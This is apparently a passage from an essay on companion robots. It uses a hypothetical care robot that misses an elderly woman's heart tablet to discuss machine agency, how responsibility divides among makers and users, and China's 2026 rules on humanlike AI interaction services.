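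Danaher answers this kind of objection by arguing that we trust facts about nerves only because we have found them together with the right behaviour, so behaviour remains the more basic evidence. Even if he is right, it would be odd to ignore a script when we find one, since we have learned that scripts can produce yelps without pain. Smids's objection is less decisive for learned behaviour, because no one wrote the response and the training may have produced something we don't yet understand. But training on human conversation can still explain why a robot talks about its feelings, as Grzankowski and colleagues conceded for language models.

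People also judge agency and experience separately, as Gary found when asking about unfairness to Robovie. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, noting that attributing competence or agency to a system does not imply that it has experiences, or a welfare that others ought to protect.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats agency as one of three necessary conditions for personhood, along with the ability to understand other agents' mental states and self-awareness, which includes being able to evaluate oneself and change as a result. Ward adds that even all three may not be sufficient. Ms Ferrer's robot could therefore be an agent without being a person, and it could be an agent even if nobody owes it anything.

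### From agency to responsibility

On another evening, the neighbour stays until midnight. The robot has learned to be discreet and waits for him to leave, so Ms Ferrer misses her heart tablet. The next day she is in hospital. If the robot is an agent, we may be tempted to say that it did this and that the people around it did not.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm rejects that step in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), which is mainly about self-driving cars and military robots. He attributes fairly sophisticated agency to such machines, but argues that they act within collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, not independently of people. In one of his comparisons, an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. Even if the child does most of the work, we hold the adult responsible.

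Applying Nyholm's approach to the missed tablet means asking who set the goal, who could stop the robot, who understood how it worked and who could change it. Ms Ferrer's daughter asked for the reminders. The company trained the robot to wait for guests to leave, and could have told it to ring someone after an hour. The daughter probably didn't know how the robot would weigh privacy against a late tablet, so the company seems to bear more of the responsibility.

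Andreas Matthias had taken an opposing view in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible for a machine because they can control it, or at least predict what it will do. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its behaviour through learning, they may be unable to do either, and it would be unfair to blame them. Since the machine is not responsible either, nobody would be responsible for what it does.

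The company may indeed have been unable to predict the failure on this particular evening. But it could predict that a learned policy would fail on some evenings, and test how it failed. Dog owners can't predict every bite, but we still expect them to use a lead. Nyholm's view seems better for a robot whose maker keeps control of its training and updates. Matthias's responsibility gap is more plausible if everyone took reasonable care and no one had reason to expect that kind of harm. Even then, a court can make somebody pay for an accident without blaming anyone.

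Learning in the home complicates this. If Ms Ferrer had pushed the robot away and so taught it to stop raising the subject, her own behaviour would be part of the explanation. Blaming her would be harsh, since the company decided that the way she touched the robot could affect a medical reminder.

Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for systems of this kind. Such a tool can pursue goals with some operational autonomy, but people still set its objectives, constraints and conditions of use. The term lets us describe the robot as acting without implying that it is to blame. We still have to divide responsibility among the people, which is often harder.

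Lawyers disagree more about how to divide responsibility than about the robot itself. The law professor Zhang Li told 法治日报 that companies must not use "autonomous machine behaviour" to dilute their liability. He says producers, sellers, service providers, operators, users and third parties may be liable, depending on the case. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes the question of who is responsible when a robot's autonomous decision causes harm as unsettled. It also describes a Florida case about a companion chatbot, in which a federal court let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. A court can decide whether a company designed its product badly without deciding whether the product is an agent.

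### What the law asks of makers

China's interim measures on humanlike AI interaction services, issued by five government bodies, have been in force since 15 July 2026. According to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures apply to services that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and communication style and offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and similar services are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

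The measures neither name robots nor exclude them. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) quotes a December 2025 draft as covering "products or services", while the final version mentions only services. A manufacturer could try to argue that it only sells a machine, but that would be difficult if the robot's conversation ran on the company's servers. The definition also depends on what the service does, not on the device that delivers it. The list of forms of interaction, which includes text, images, audio and video, is open-ended too.

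Early commentators have assumed that physical products fall within the rules. *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026), a report by the news outlet Jiemian (界面), found that most AI toys for minors did not yet meet the requirements. 段 and colleagues at Han Kun advise companies to check each function of a product, because one robot can fall under several sets of rules. None of this is a court ruling, and *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the definitions still need work and that direct and indirect providers should have separate duties. That distinction would matter for a robot whose maker buys its language model from another company.

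Read literally, the definition would cover some of the robots in this section and not others. A talking companion like ElliQ would probably be covered if a company offered it in China. Paro and aibo imitate animals, so it is doubtful whether they imitate a natural person's personality, however attached their owners become. Ms Ferrer's timed reminder would not be covered. Her learned robot would not be covered either if it only looked after the tablet, but it probably would be if it also kept her company every evening. It makes no difference whether the behaviour was learned or programmed, as long as the service uses AI.

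Several of the duties concern the goals discussed above. Providers must not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They must not flatter users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. The law professor Chen Liang, quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), expects this to push companies away from seeking maximum immersion and user loyalty. A reward of one point per minute of conversation would be hard to defend under such a rule, though a regulator would first have to discover it.

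Other duties would change what the robot does in Ms Ferrer's flat:

- It must make clear that she is dealing with AI and not a person, and remind her of this prominently if she shows signs of excessive dependence.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must draw her attention to the time.
- If she asks to end the interaction, for instance by voice, it must stop promptly and not keep talking to hold her there.
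- If she is clearly in a situation that threatens her life or health, the provider must offer help and contact her guardian or emergency contact.
- The provider needs her separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from their conversations, which would presumably include her heart medication.

The drafters seem to have had apps in mind. It isn't obvious when "continuous use" begins for a robot that is in the room all day. The right to end an interaction could also conflict with the tablet reminder. If Ms Ferrer says "that's enough for tonight" at ten to eight, a robot that shuts down completely won't give the reminder. A maker could avoid this by letting her end the conversation and the reminders separately.

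The measures also require providers to give older users guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond to their requests for help. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again in certain cases, such as when it reaches a million registered users. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines go up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Those are small sums for a company with 13,000 orders, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service. Some companies reacted before the rules took effect. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending their AI agent features.

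A robot raises problems that an app doesn't, and other Chinese rules deal with some of them. A robot's body adds the danger of physical injury and a camera that moves around the home. 段 and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily increase the risk of emotional dependence, since people can project a great deal onto a voice or a line of text. China's 2026 system of standards for humanoid robots covers collisions and emergency stops. Separate measures on ethics review, in force since April 2026, may require outside experts to examine companion robots that strongly affect people's emotions.

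Elsewhere, the rules that 段 and colleagues describe mostly cover disclosure and crisis response. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with a machine. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and intervene. Italy's data protection authority has fined the companion app Replika five million euros.

The Chinese measures impose duties on the companies that provide a service and give the system neither duties nor rights. Zhang advises robot makers to include an emergency stop button and a visible sign when the camera or microphone is on, and not to promise in advertising that their robots will replace a family's affection or cure loneliness.
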